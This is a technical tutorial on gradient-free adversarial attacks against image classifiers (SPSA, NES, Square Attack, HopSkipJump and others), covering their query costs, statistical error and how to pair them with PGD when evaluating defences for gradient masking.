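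ZOO is a poor test for gradient masking because its probes are close together. It moves a pixel value up and down by 0.0001 on the 0–1 scale, so its two probes are about 0.05 apart on the 0–255 scale. If a defence rounds to multiples of 4 on that scale, the probes would fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary for only about one pixel value in 80 after a random start, and the gradient estimates for the rest would be zero.

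NES (natural evolution strategies) starts from a different idea and arrives at almost the same estimator as SPSA. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) replaces the loss $F(x)$ by its average over normally distributed points around $x$, and follows the gradient of this average:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[F(x+\sigma u)], \qquad \nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(x+\sigma u)-F(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u\right]$$

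This is SPSA's formula with normally distributed entries instead of $\pm 1$ and $\sigma$ instead of $\delta$. For a linear loss, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{n/(n+D+1)}$. SPSA has $D-1$ instead of $D+1$, but the difference is negligible with thousands of pixel values.

SPSA and NES smooth a masked loss slightly differently. NES multiplies the slope of a wave with frequency vector $w$ by $e^{-\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2/2}$. For the single-pixel ripple with a cycle of 8 levels, NES with $\sigma = 0.01$ keeps 13% of the slope, while SPSA keeps 45%. If the ripple is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, NES smooths it as little as SPSA does.

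Bandit attacks keep one gradient estimate $v$ throughout the attack and update it at each step. They measure the loss a short distance along $v + \beta u$ and along $v - \beta u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is a small number. They correct $v$ using the difference, then move the image along $v$. This takes two queries per step, while SPSA usually takes hundreds or thousands. On a linear loss, the difference between the two measurements depends on $u$ but not on $v$, so keeping $v$ between steps has much the same effect as Adam's running average.

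Bandit attacks also save queries by tiling, which means drawing one random number for a whole block of neighbouring pixels. If the gradient of an ImageNet classifier were constant within each block of a 32 by 32 grid, the attack would have 3,072 unknowns to estimate instead of 150,528. An estimate from 128 directions would then have a cosine of 0.20 with the true gradient instead of 0.03. Real gradients vary within blocks, and a tiled attack misses that variation.

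### SPSA, NES and ZOO on the same network

Uesato and colleagues ran all three attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy on unperturbed images. They used 100 images, a perturbation budget of 2/255 and at most 300 steps. The batch size is the number of finite differences per step. SPSA and NES take these in random directions, while ZOO takes each one by changing a single pixel value. The figures are percentages.

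| Batch size | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under NES | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The original table's caption begins by calling these figures attack success rates, but they are the model's accuracies after the attack. If they were success rates, every attack would get worse with more computation.

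SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image, as the formulas predict. ZOO is far behind, partly because it ran without its coarse grid and its method for picking important pixels. At a batch size of 256, it could adjust at most half of the pixel values in 300 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because at a batch size of 8,192 it visited each value about 16 times on average and still left 10% accuracy. Rounding error may have contributed. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over an ImageNet image and the logits are around 10, changing one pixel value by 0.0001 in each direction alters the loss by only about half the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers.

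Uesato and colleagues concluded that the choice of gradient-free optimiser matters relatively little, and their data support this for SPSA and NES on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller, all three attacks reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 queries.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. It uses random search, a method from 1963 that proposes a random change and keeps it only if it improves the objective. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows.

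1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full $\varepsilon$, with the sign chosen at random. Evaluate the margin loss.
2. Choose a random position for a square of side $h$, where $h$ shrinks during the attack on a fixed schedule.
3. For each colour channel, choose a random sign and set every value in the square to its original value plus or minus $\varepsilon$, clipped to the valid pixel range.
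4. Evaluate the margin loss. Keep the new image if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Stop when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

(The published pseudocode initialises the best loss with that of the unperturbed image, where it should use the striped one. The update formula in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) leaves out the test in step 4, without which the attack would wander at random.)

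Each step uses one query. Every image the attack tries changes each pixel value by the full budget, except where the value is clipped at black or white, because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually do the same. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value moves by 16 levels when its perturbation changes sign, which is far enough to cross several boundaries of a defence that rounds to multiples of 4.

The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies a small filter at every position in the image. A filter responds most strongly when the changed region covers it completely. A 3 by 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 by 6 square, 14 inside a 4 by 9 rectangle of the same area, and none inside a 2 by 18 strip. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels. Starting from random noise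 instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91.

The schedule starts with squares that cover a fraction $p$ of the image, and halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. AutoAttack sets $p$ to 0.8, so on CIFAR-10 the side shrinks from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries but uses the schedule meant for 10,000, so it never reaches the squares of 3 and 2 pixels. A 4 by 4 square has 841 possible positions and 8 combinations of signs, or 6,728 possible changes. The last 1,000 queries can test at most 15% of them, so a failed run leaves most of the small changes to its final image untested. When Croce and Hein doubled the queries and used ten runs on the model of Xiao and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, though they tested only 500 images the second time.

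Gradient masking can affect the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, although they say that it "is not affected by gradient masking". A ripple of amplitude 0.02 in the loss can shift the comparison between two images by 0.04, and this can reverse the result for any square whose real effect is smaller. Their convergence proof doesn't cover the attack that people run. It covers a variant that uses a separate random sign for every pixel, and it assumes a smooth loss and no budget constraint.

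SimBA is a simpler search, mainly for ℓ2 budgets, which limit the overall length of the perturbation. It tries one direction at a time from a fixed set, either single pixel values or wave patterns across the image. It takes a small step forwards, then one backwards if the first doesn't help, and keeps whichever makes the correct class less probable. The directions are at right angles, so later steps can't undo a bad one. Square Attack also has an ℓ2 version, which removes the perturbation from one randomly placed square and uses that share of the budget in another.

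### Comparisons with a limited number of queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels) and up to 10,000 queries per image. On Inception v3, the hardest of the three networks to attack, the bandits attack failed on 3.4% of images and averaged 957 queries when it succeeded. SignHunter, which flips the signs of ever smaller blocks, failed on 1.0% and averaged 471 queries, while Square Attack failed on 0.3% and averaged 197. On VGG-16, the median for Square Attack was a single query, so its initial stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images that the attack broke. Results on such vulnerable networks show how fast an attack is, but they are little guide to how it will do on a robust model.

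Average query counts can also be misleading when they cover only successful attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average includes harder images. On the images that SimBA, bandits and Square Attack all broke, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

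The attacks differ more on models with masked gradients. An MNIST (handwritten digit) model with a defence called clean logit pairing kept 33.3% accuracy under the bandits attack, 62.1% under SignHunter and 6.1% under Square Attack.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) independently compares attacks on CIFAR-10 defences, but does not include Square Attack. Each attack was allowed 20,000 queries per image at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Besides NES and SPSA, the comparison includes NATTACK, which learns a normal distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial. The gradient attack in the table is BIM (PGD without the random start), which was adapted for defences that obfuscate gradients. All figures are accuracies in percent.

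| Defence | No attack | BIM | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 84.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 55.8 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 23.5 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 48.6 |

On both adversarially trained networks, NATTACK comes within a point of the gradient attack, while SPSA leaves accuracy 8 to 13 points higher. The 20,000-query limit put SPSA at a disadvantage because it allows only one step at the setting that Uesato and colleagues published, where each step takes 16,384 queries. SPSA beats NES by 2 to 4 points on these networks. Their formulas can't explain a gap that large, so differences in step size or other settings are the likelier cause.

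The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. NES and SPSA hardly affect it, even though the gradient attack lowers its accuracy to 23.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the defense's random predictions, which they say make the estimated gradients useless.

### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack and not SPSA

Besides Square Attack and the two PGD variants, AutoAttack contains FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. FAB runs once for each of nine target classes. Each gradient attack run has 100 iterations, and Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries.

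Croce and Hein wanted attacks that don't all fail on the same models and that need no tuning. They chose Square Attack because it doesn't approximate the gradient, needs few queries and has few parameters, which carry over between models and datasets. SPSA, which they don't discuss, fits these criteria less well. It follows an estimated gradient, so it is more like the PGD variants. The evaluator must also choose $\delta$, the learning rate and the number of directions, and the best $\delta$ depends on the form of masking.

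SPSA would also do badly with so few queries. A limit of 5,000 allows 100 steps with 25 directions each, which gives an expected cosine of only 0.09 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein and Dong and colleagues seem to have tested the same public network from Mądry and colleagues. Square Attack left 53.1% accuracy after 5,000 queries, and SPSA left 61.1% after 20,000. (Croce and Hein are also two of the four people who developed Square Attack, so they knew its strengths well.)

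Square Attack works poorly against randomised defences. It compares each new loss with the best so far, and on a random model that best value may have occurred by chance. The attack then rejects real improvements because they don't beat it. For these defences, Croce and Hein changed the attack to average the loss over 20 forward passes, and cut the number of iterations to 1,000 to save time. On a randomised ensemble with 82.39% accuracy, the modified attack reduced accuracy only to 78.61%, while a PGD variant with averaged gradients reduced it to 48.81%.

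AutoAttack's component attacks were chosen by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds ensembles automatically from the same attacks and also relies on diversity among them.

### Attacks that need only the label

A decision-based attack can't measure whether a change has brought the image closer to an error. Most such attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, often one far outside the budget, and reduce its distance from the original. The evaluator counts the attack as successful if the final distance is within the budget.

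Boundary Attack was the first attack of this kind. It takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original image roughly constant, then a small step towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack keeps it; otherwise, it tries again. The image moves randomly along the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, and gradually approaches the original.

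HopSkipJump uses the model's predicted labels to estimate which direction to move. It first locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a misclassified image and the original. It then tries many small random steps $u_i$ from that point and records $s_i = +1$ if the model misclassifies the result and $-1$ if not. The average of $s_i u_i$ points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the misclassified region. The attack moves in that direction and then searches for the boundary again.

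One label per query gives more information than one might expect. For a flat boundary and $m$ normally distributed steps, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos] \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{m + \tfrac{\pi}{2} D}}$$

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump reaches a cosine of 0.88 with 16,384 labels, while SPSA reaches 0.85 with the same number of queries. HopSkipJump is this accurate only right at the boundary, because further away all the labels are the same. It must also use queries to find the boundary, and it often starts much further from the original input than SPSA. A jagged boundary can mislead HopSkipJump, as a rippled loss can SPSA.

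RayS is designed for ℓ∞ budgets and does not estimate a gradient direction. It considers only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and searches for the pattern of signs that causes an error at the smallest amount. At each step, it flips the signs in one block of the image and uses a single query to check whether the new pattern still causes an error at the smallest amount found so far. If so, it finds the new smallest amount by binary search; otherwise, it discards the flip. The blocks get smaller as the search proceeds.

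An evaluator should match the attack to the norm of the budget. Boundary Attack minimises the ℓ2 distance, so it can find a perturbation that is small in ℓ2 but changes a few pixels by far more than an ℓ∞ budget allows. Restricting an ℓ2 attack to perturbations that change all pixel values equally can also weaken it. SignHunter's ℓ2 version has this restriction, and it left an MNIST network with 94.9% accuracy, while the ℓ2 version of Square Attack left it with 2.4%.

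### Matching the attack to the model

The attacks rely on different properties of the model, so they are useful against different kinds of masking. SPSA and NES need a loss that slopes towards an adversarial image once the fine detail is averaged out. They are a good choice when small ripples or rounding steps make the gradient misleading, provided the probes are far enough apart. Square Attack doesn't need a slope at any scale, so it also works on a loss with large jumps, but it needs scores that respond to a change of one square. If a system reports a probability of exactly 1 before and after every change, SPSA's differences are all zero and Square Attack never accepts a change to its initial stripes.

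Decision-based attacks still work in that case, because saturated or rounded scores don't move the decision boundary. But they are seldom the best first choice in a white-box evaluation. If only the probabilities are saturated, the evaluator can read the logits and use a score-based attack. Using only the labels is better when the model has no finer scores, for example because it takes a vote among a few classifiers as its final step.

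| Situation | Attack to run | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network whose gradients may mislead, with logits available | SPSA or NES on the margin loss | Use thousands of directions per step and try several values of δ |
| Model with rounding or other jumps | Square Attack, then SPSA with a wide δ | ZOO's default probes are too close together |
| Only a few thousand queries per image | Square Attack | A single short run leaves many small changes untested |
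| Score needed for comparison with published defences | AutoAttack | Its Square Attack stops at 5,000 queries |
| Probabilities available but not logits | Square Attack or NES on differences of log-probabilities | Check that the probabilities aren't rounded to 0 or 1 |
| Large images and a gradient estimator | Bandits or another tiled estimator | The coarse grid can exclude adversarial images |
| Label only, or scores too coarse to compare, ℓ∞ budget | RayS | It tries only equal changes to all pixel values |
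| Label only, or scores too coarse to compare, ℓ2 budget | HopSkipJump, or Boundary Attack if the boundary is jagged | Count only final images within the budget |
| Random predictions | PGD with averaged gradients, then a score-based attack with averaged losses | Without averaging, a gradient-free attack may fail on a weak model |

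## What gradient-free attacks cost

At the settings Uesato and colleagues published, each SPSA step takes 16,384 queries, two for each of 8,192 directions, so an attack that runs for all 100 steps takes 1,638,400 queries per image. PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 100 steps of PGD are equivalent to about 300 forward passes, and SPSA takes about 5,500 times as much compute. That estimate for PGD includes gradients for the network's weights, which an attack doesn't need. Skipping them reduces PGD to about 200 forward passes and raises the ratio to about 8,200.

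The table compares common settings for an image that the attack never breaks. Uesato and colleagues don't report running times, so the last column assumes a GPU that makes 10,000 forward passes per second on CIFAR-10 images. The true rate depends on the network and the hardware.

| Attack | Cost per image, in forward passes | Relative to PGD | Time for 1,000 unbroken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA, Torchattacks default | 256 | 0.9 | 26 seconds |
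| PGD, 100 steps | 300 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Square Attack, as in AutoAttack | 5,000 | 17 | 8 minutes |
| Any attack at the limit of Dong and colleagues | 20,000 | 67 | 33 minutes |
| SPSA, published settings | 1,638,400 | 5,461 | 46 hours |

Parallel hardware only slightly narrows the gap between SPSA and PGD. The queries within one SPSA step are independent, so a GPU can process them in large batches, which Uesato and colleagues give as one reason for averaging many directions. PGD's steps must run in sequence, but an evaluator can use the GPU just as fully by attacking many images at once.

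### Unbroken images use the whole budget

*Dashed Line Defense*, a 2026 paper on defending against score-based attacks, describes the loop that most such attacks share: the attack continues while the margin is positive and queries remain. An image that breaks early is cheap, and one that never breaks costs the full budget. If a share $r$ of the images survives, the budget is $Q$ queries, and the broken images take $q$ queries on average, the average cost per image is

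$$rQ + (1-r)\,q$$

If SPSA needs ten steps for every image it breaks, attacking a model with no robustness takes 163,840 queries per image. On the adversarially trained network of Uesato and colleagues, where 51% of images survived SPSA, the average would be about 916,000 queries per image, with 91% of all queries used on the surviving images.

Query counts from undefended models are a poor basis for planning an evaluation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SPSA brought accuracy below 5% after 2,048 queries per image, 1/800 of the full budget. For ImageNet, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports that Square Attack averaged 401 queries on a ResNet-50, with a 99.8% success rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues had measured an average of 73 on an undefended ResNet-50, so these averages vary several-fold even between similar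 tests. If half the images survive, the average over all images is at least half the query limit, because the attack uses the full limit on each survivor.

A slow defence also makes each query take longer. PixelDefend's original optimisation loop evaluates a generative model once per pixel. Uesato and colleagues replaced this loop with a faster gradient-based version, but could still attack only 100 images. They describe the heavy computation as a form of obscurity, because a longer attack might have found more adversarial images. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged the loss over 20 forward passes, which multiplies the computation for each comparison by 20.

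### How the cost grows with the number of pixels

The gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, and a query returns only one loss. A short calculation shows what this does to the cost. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $D$ the number of pixel values and $n$ the number of directions per step, and suppose that the curvature of the loss is at most $c$ in every direction. If $\delta$ is small enough for its bias to be negligible, a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ along the SPSA estimate reduces the loss on average by at least

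$$\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{c\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g\rVert^2\left(1+\frac{D-1}{n}\right)$$

The second term comes from the squared length of the estimate, which is mostly noise when $n$ is small. Choosing the best $\eta$ gives a guaranteed average reduction of

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2c}\cdot\frac{n}{n+D-1}$$

A step along the exact gradient would guarantee progress of $\lVert g\rVert^2/2c$. An SPSA step guarantees a fraction of this, equal to the square of the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients. Since each SPSA step takes $2n$ queries, matching the guaranteed progress of one exact gradient step takes about $2(n+D-1)$ queries.

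With a few directions per step, this is about 6,100 queries on CIFAR-10 and 301,000 on ImageNet, the same as measuring every pixel value separately. With 8,192 directions, it is about 22,500 on CIFAR-10, almost four times the minimum, but only 5% above the minimum on ImageNet, because 8,192 is small compared with the 150,528 pixel values. Uesato and colleagues chose this large batch for reliability and say a smaller one would save queries. In their tests, attacks with larger batches took longer to find their first adversarial images but eventually found them more reliably.

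The same growth with dimension appears in general theorems about optimisation. *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022) attributes it to the same cause, the excess length of an estimate from one random direction. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied how to minimise a convex function over a bounded region using pairs of possibly noisy function values. After $k$ steps, the guaranteed error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ for an ordinary stochastic gradient method and to $\sqrt{D/k}$ for their gradient-free method, which therefore needs about $D$ times as many steps to reach the same error. They also proved that no method limited to such values can improve on this rate by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor.

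Removing the noise doesn't remove the factor. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, assumed exact function values, unlimited precision and free computation between queries. For smooth convex functions with a minimum within distance $R$ of the origin, they proved that the number of queries needed to reach an error $\tau$ grows at least as fast as

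$$D\,\min\left\{D,\ \sqrt{\frac{cR^2}{\tau}}\right\}$$

The square root is proportional to the number of steps that an accelerated gradient method needs, so the count for a gradient-free method is again larger by a factor of $D$. Dorn and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Nesterov and Spokoiny with a method that achieves this rate. The two bounds match, up to a constant, for errors between $cR^2/D^2$ and $cR^2/32$.

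These theorems describe how the number of queries grows, but they don't give a usable estimate for any one attack. Dorn and colleagues' full bound includes a constant of 1/4,096, and for 3,072 variables it guarantees a minimum of only 960 to 2,304 queries, depending on the error. The theorems also concern the hardest convex functions, whereas a classifier's loss isn't convex and an attacker only needs to make the margin negative. SPSA could therefore break most images on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 queries each, a third of the number needed for one exact gradient. An attack on a robust model has less room for error, since it may have to push the margin almost as low as the perturbation budget allows.

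One group of methods reduces the factor of $D$ to about $\sqrt{D}$ if the solution differs from the starting point in only a few variables. This doesn't help an ℓ∞ attack, which usually changes every pixel value by the full budget. The squared ℓ1 length of such a perturbation is $D$ times its squared ℓ2 length, and *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* finds no improvement in that case.

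A gradient with low-dimensional structure is a more promising exception. *FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new data without backpropagation, summarises earlier results in which the number of queries grows linearly with the gradient's intrinsic dimension and only logarithmically with the number of variables. The paper's own analysis assumes that the loss curves appreciably in only $r$ directions. Errors in the flat directions then matter little, and $r$ replaces $D$ in the query count. A model with masked gradients may not meet this assumption, because a loss that ripples finely with every pixel value would curve in thousands of directions.

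### Small subsets and their sampling error

Evaluators often test fewer images to limit the number of queries. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 random test images for every defence except PixelDefend. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, but nine were transfer attacks, which build adversarial images on another model and need very few queries to the target.

If $m$ images are a random sample and a share $\hat p$ of them survives the attack, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the share that would survive among all such images:

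$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The table applies it to three subset sizes. The last column gives the most queries that SPSA could use at its published settings.

| Images tested | None survive | 10% survive | 50% survive | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–3.7% | 5.5–17.4% | 40.4–59.6% | 164 million |
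| 1,000 | 0–0.4% | 8.3–12.0% | 46.9–53.1% | 1.64 billion |
| 10,000 | 0–0.04% | 9.4–10.6% | 49.0–51.0% | 16.4 billion |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many images. With PixelDefend, 10 of the 100 images were still classified correctly after the attack, so accuracy under the same attack could plausibly be as high as 17.4% on the full test set. The summary table in Uesato and colleagues' paper nevertheless lists "<10%" as an upper bound. The error hardly affects their argument, since accuracy had been 75% under a transfer attack, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two defences that differ by five percentage points.

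The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for a biased choice of images, or for adversarial images that the attack missed, which make the whole range too high as an estimate of true robust accuracy. For example, when Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that resizes and pads images at random, their accuracy figures differed from those of its designers, who had included only images that every member of a fixed ensemble classified correctly.

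Small subsets are especially likely to miss rare failures of PGD. Uesato and colleagues found that, on their adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on 0.2% of images. If that is the true rate, a sample of 100 images has an 82% chance of containing no such image, and a sample of 1,000 has a 14% chance. An evaluator would need about 1,500 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

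### Weak settings and little tuning

The other way to save computation is to weaken the attack. Dong and colleagues set a limit of 20,000 queries, which is 1.2% of the published SPSA budget, and the Torchattacks default uses less computation than 100 steps of PGD.

The number of queries also makes SPSA hard to tune. Trying three values of $\delta$ and three learning rates from five random starting points takes 45 runs, or up to 74 million SPSA queries per image. A PGD search with 45 runs takes the equivalent of 13,500 forward passes, which is less than a single SPSA step. An evaluator can easily end up comparing a carefully tuned PGD attack with SPSA at its default settings. This favours PGD most on the models where SPSA is meant to serve as a check, because the right $\delta$ depends on the form of masking.

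AutoAttack's fixed settings avoid much of this problem. Its gradient attacks make up to 19 runs of 100 steps on an image that survives, equivalent to roughly 5,700 forward passes if each step counts as three. The gradient-free Square Attack adds 5,000, a little under half of the total computation.

### Why adversarial training uses gradients

Adversarial training runs a new attack on each training image in every epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs require 5 million attacks. With ten steps of PGD, each attack takes about as much compute as 30 forward passes, and all 5 million take about four hours on the GPU assumed above. With ten steps of SPSA and 8,192 directions per step, they would take 819 billion queries and more than two and a half years.

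A trainer could reduce each attack to 200 queries by cutting the number of directions to ten. But the estimated gradient would then have an expected cosine of only 0.06 with the true one, and the network might learn to defeat that weak attack without becoming robust. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar problem with gradient-based attacks, where training against a single-step attack produced gradient masking.

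They conclude that adversarial training, as researchers practised it in 2018, would not be viable for non-differentiable models. Adding a non-differentiable step to a network therefore makes it harder to attack with PGD and harder to train against attacks on the complete model. A differentiable substitute for that step could restore usable gradients for both purposes.

### Faster methods since 2025

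Recent work has made gradient-free optimisation faster, mostly by making better use of past queries. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-AdaZO, which changes one line of an Adam-style optimiser. Adam divides its steps by the typical size of the gradient estimates, calculated from the squares of the individual estimates. When the estimates are very noisy, noise accounts for most of their size, so the divisor is large and the steps are short. R-AdaZO calculates the divisor from the squares of the running average of the estimates, which is less noisy.

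Shu and colleagues attacked one MNIST image five times with each method, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. On average, R-AdaZO succeeded after 2,900 iterations, ZO-AdaMM (an Adam-style method) after 15,500, and a method based on RMSProp (a simpler optimizer related to Adam) after 15,600. Each iteration used three queries, one for each of two random directions and one at the current image, so the averages correspond to about 8,700, 46,500 and 46,800 queries.

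Longer steps can explain most of this gain. At the averaging setting Shu and colleagues used, the running average has 1/19 of the noise variance of a single estimate. If noise dominates, R-AdaZO's divisor is $\sqrt{19}\approx 4.4$ times smaller, so its steps are about 4.4 times as long at the same learning rate. The measured speed-up was 5.4 times on the MNIST image and between 2.5 and 4.3 times on the other tasks. All the methods used the same learning rate, so raising it for the older ones might have closed much of the gap.

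The benefit also depends on how noisy the estimates are. With 8,192 directions on CIFAR-10 and a roughly constant gradient, the change would make SPSA's steps only about 16% longer. On ImageNet, the same number of directions gives a much noisier estimate, and the change would make the steps about three times as long.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, introduced ZoAR, which combines the latest queries with those from earlier steps. Reusing older queries reduces noise but makes the estimate slightly out of date, because they describe the loss around earlier images. ZoAR also compares each loss with the average of recent losses rather than with a single measurement at the current image. In an attack on an MNIST network, it reduced the average number of iterations from 2,330 to 856 with R-AdaZO's update rule, and from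 6,530 to 1,100 with ZO-AdaMM's. These counts depend heavily on the setup. In the test by Shu and colleagues, ZO-AdaMM without ZoAR needed 15,500 iterations, more than twice the 6,530 here.

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a still newer method that also reuses queries to estimate the curvature of the loss. Its attack experiment again uses an MNIST network. Other kinds of attack have been tested on ImageNet. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* reports that a learned attack had a 100% success rate with at most 3,500 queries, while competing attacks were allowed up to 10,000. However, the learned attack's largest pixel change was slightly above theirs, and the comparison used standard classifiers.

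None of these speed-ups can be assumed to carry over to a robust model on large images. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and an ImageNet image has 192 times as many. The MNIST budget of 0.2 allows a change of 51 levels out of 255, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 8. The experiments also measure how soon an attack succeeds, but most of the computation in evaluating a robust model goes to images on which the attack never succeeds. A faster optimiser may reach its lowest margin sooner on those images, but the evaluator still has to decide how long to continue before giving up. Even with the full 5.4-fold gain, SPSA at its published settings would need about 1,000 times as much computation as PGD.

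## Running a gradient-free attack beside PGD

A full SPSA run takes thousands of times as much computation as PGD, so it makes sense to use PGD for most of the evaluation. The evaluator first sets the parameters the two attacks share and runs PGD until it stops improving. The evaluator then tests SPSA on a model it should break, tunes it on a few images, and runs it with its full budget on the images PGD could not break.

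### What the two attacks share

Both attacks need the same images, ε, valid pixel range, loss and definition of success. Images the model already misclassifies count as errors and need no attack. Many classifiers standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. That step belongs inside the model, so both attacks work on the original pixel values and ε is on the same scale for both.

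Library defaults can give PGD and SPSA different losses without the evaluator noticing. In CleverHans' *attacks module*, PGD maximises cross-entropy unless the user supplies another function, whereas SPSA minimises the margin loss. Running both at their defaults therefore compares two losses as well as two search methods. On Pang and colleagues' model, Square Attack did far better than PGD with cross-entropy, but PGD with a rescaled margin loss did better still, so the gradients were usable.

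Uesato and colleagues gave PGD and SPSA the same margin loss, the same Adam optimiser and the same kind of random start, so the attacks differed only in how they obtained the gradient. CleverHans has a general routine that runs the same projection and stopping rule with either exact or estimated gradients. A matched PGD run is best for comparing the two searches. To measure robust accuracy, the evaluator should also run the strongest PGD available, whatever its optimiser.

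The stopping rule can change the result. SPSA evaluates the loss at its probes and not at the current image, so code that returns only the last image may miss an earlier success. According to CleverHans, the optimiser can move from an adversarial image back to a correctly classified one, and stopping once the loss falls below zero guarantees that the attack returns any adversarial image it reaches. Uesato and colleagues stopped at a margin of −5, so their attack could still lose an image that reaches −3 and then drifts back above zero. Checking the margin after each projection and keeping the image with the lowest margin avoids this problem with one extra query per step.

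A stored image file has whole-number pixel values, so the evaluator should also round each adversarial image to whole-number values and classify it again. If the original image has whole-number values and ε is a whole number of pixel levels, rounding can't take a pixel outside the budget.

### Running PGD until it stops improving

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve flattens, then doubling the steps to check that success no longer rises. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps at a step size of 1/255, though they also cite a case that needed a million. They advise trying several step sizes and report that at least ten random starting points have worked well.

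If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD never moves from its starting point, but it still passes the doubling test. The evaluator should therefore also plot the loss for a few images and confirm that it falls as the attack proceeds.

Thorough PGD takes much less compute than SPSA. Ten starts of 1,000 steps on 1,000 images take at most the equivalent of 30 million forward passes, about 2% of SPSA's maximum for the same images. A full SPSA run on one image can take as much compute as 546,000 PGD steps. Poorly tuned PGD leaves more images for SPSA to attack and makes any SPSA success harder to interpret.

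### Checking SPSA on a model that should break

An implementation error can make SPSA fail on every model, so the evaluator should first attack an undefended copy of the model. Uesato and colleagues reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 94.5% accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 queries per image. That limit allows 64 steps with 256 directions each. On 100 images, the check takes at most 3.3 million queries, or under six minutes at 10,000 forward passes per second. If accuracy stays well above zero, likely causes are a wrong sign in the loss, a wrong pixel scale or too few steps.

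If the defence has a non-differentiable component, Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking an undefended model with that component added. For a defence that rounds pixel values, that model is an ordinarily trained network with the rounding in front. SPSA should still reduce accuracy to about 0%, as it did when Uesato and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of an ImageNet classifier. If it doesn't, the component is blocking SPSA too, and its failure on the full defence would not be evidence of robustness. With a random defence, the equivalent check is to freeze the random draw, and if the attack still fails, it probably has a fault.

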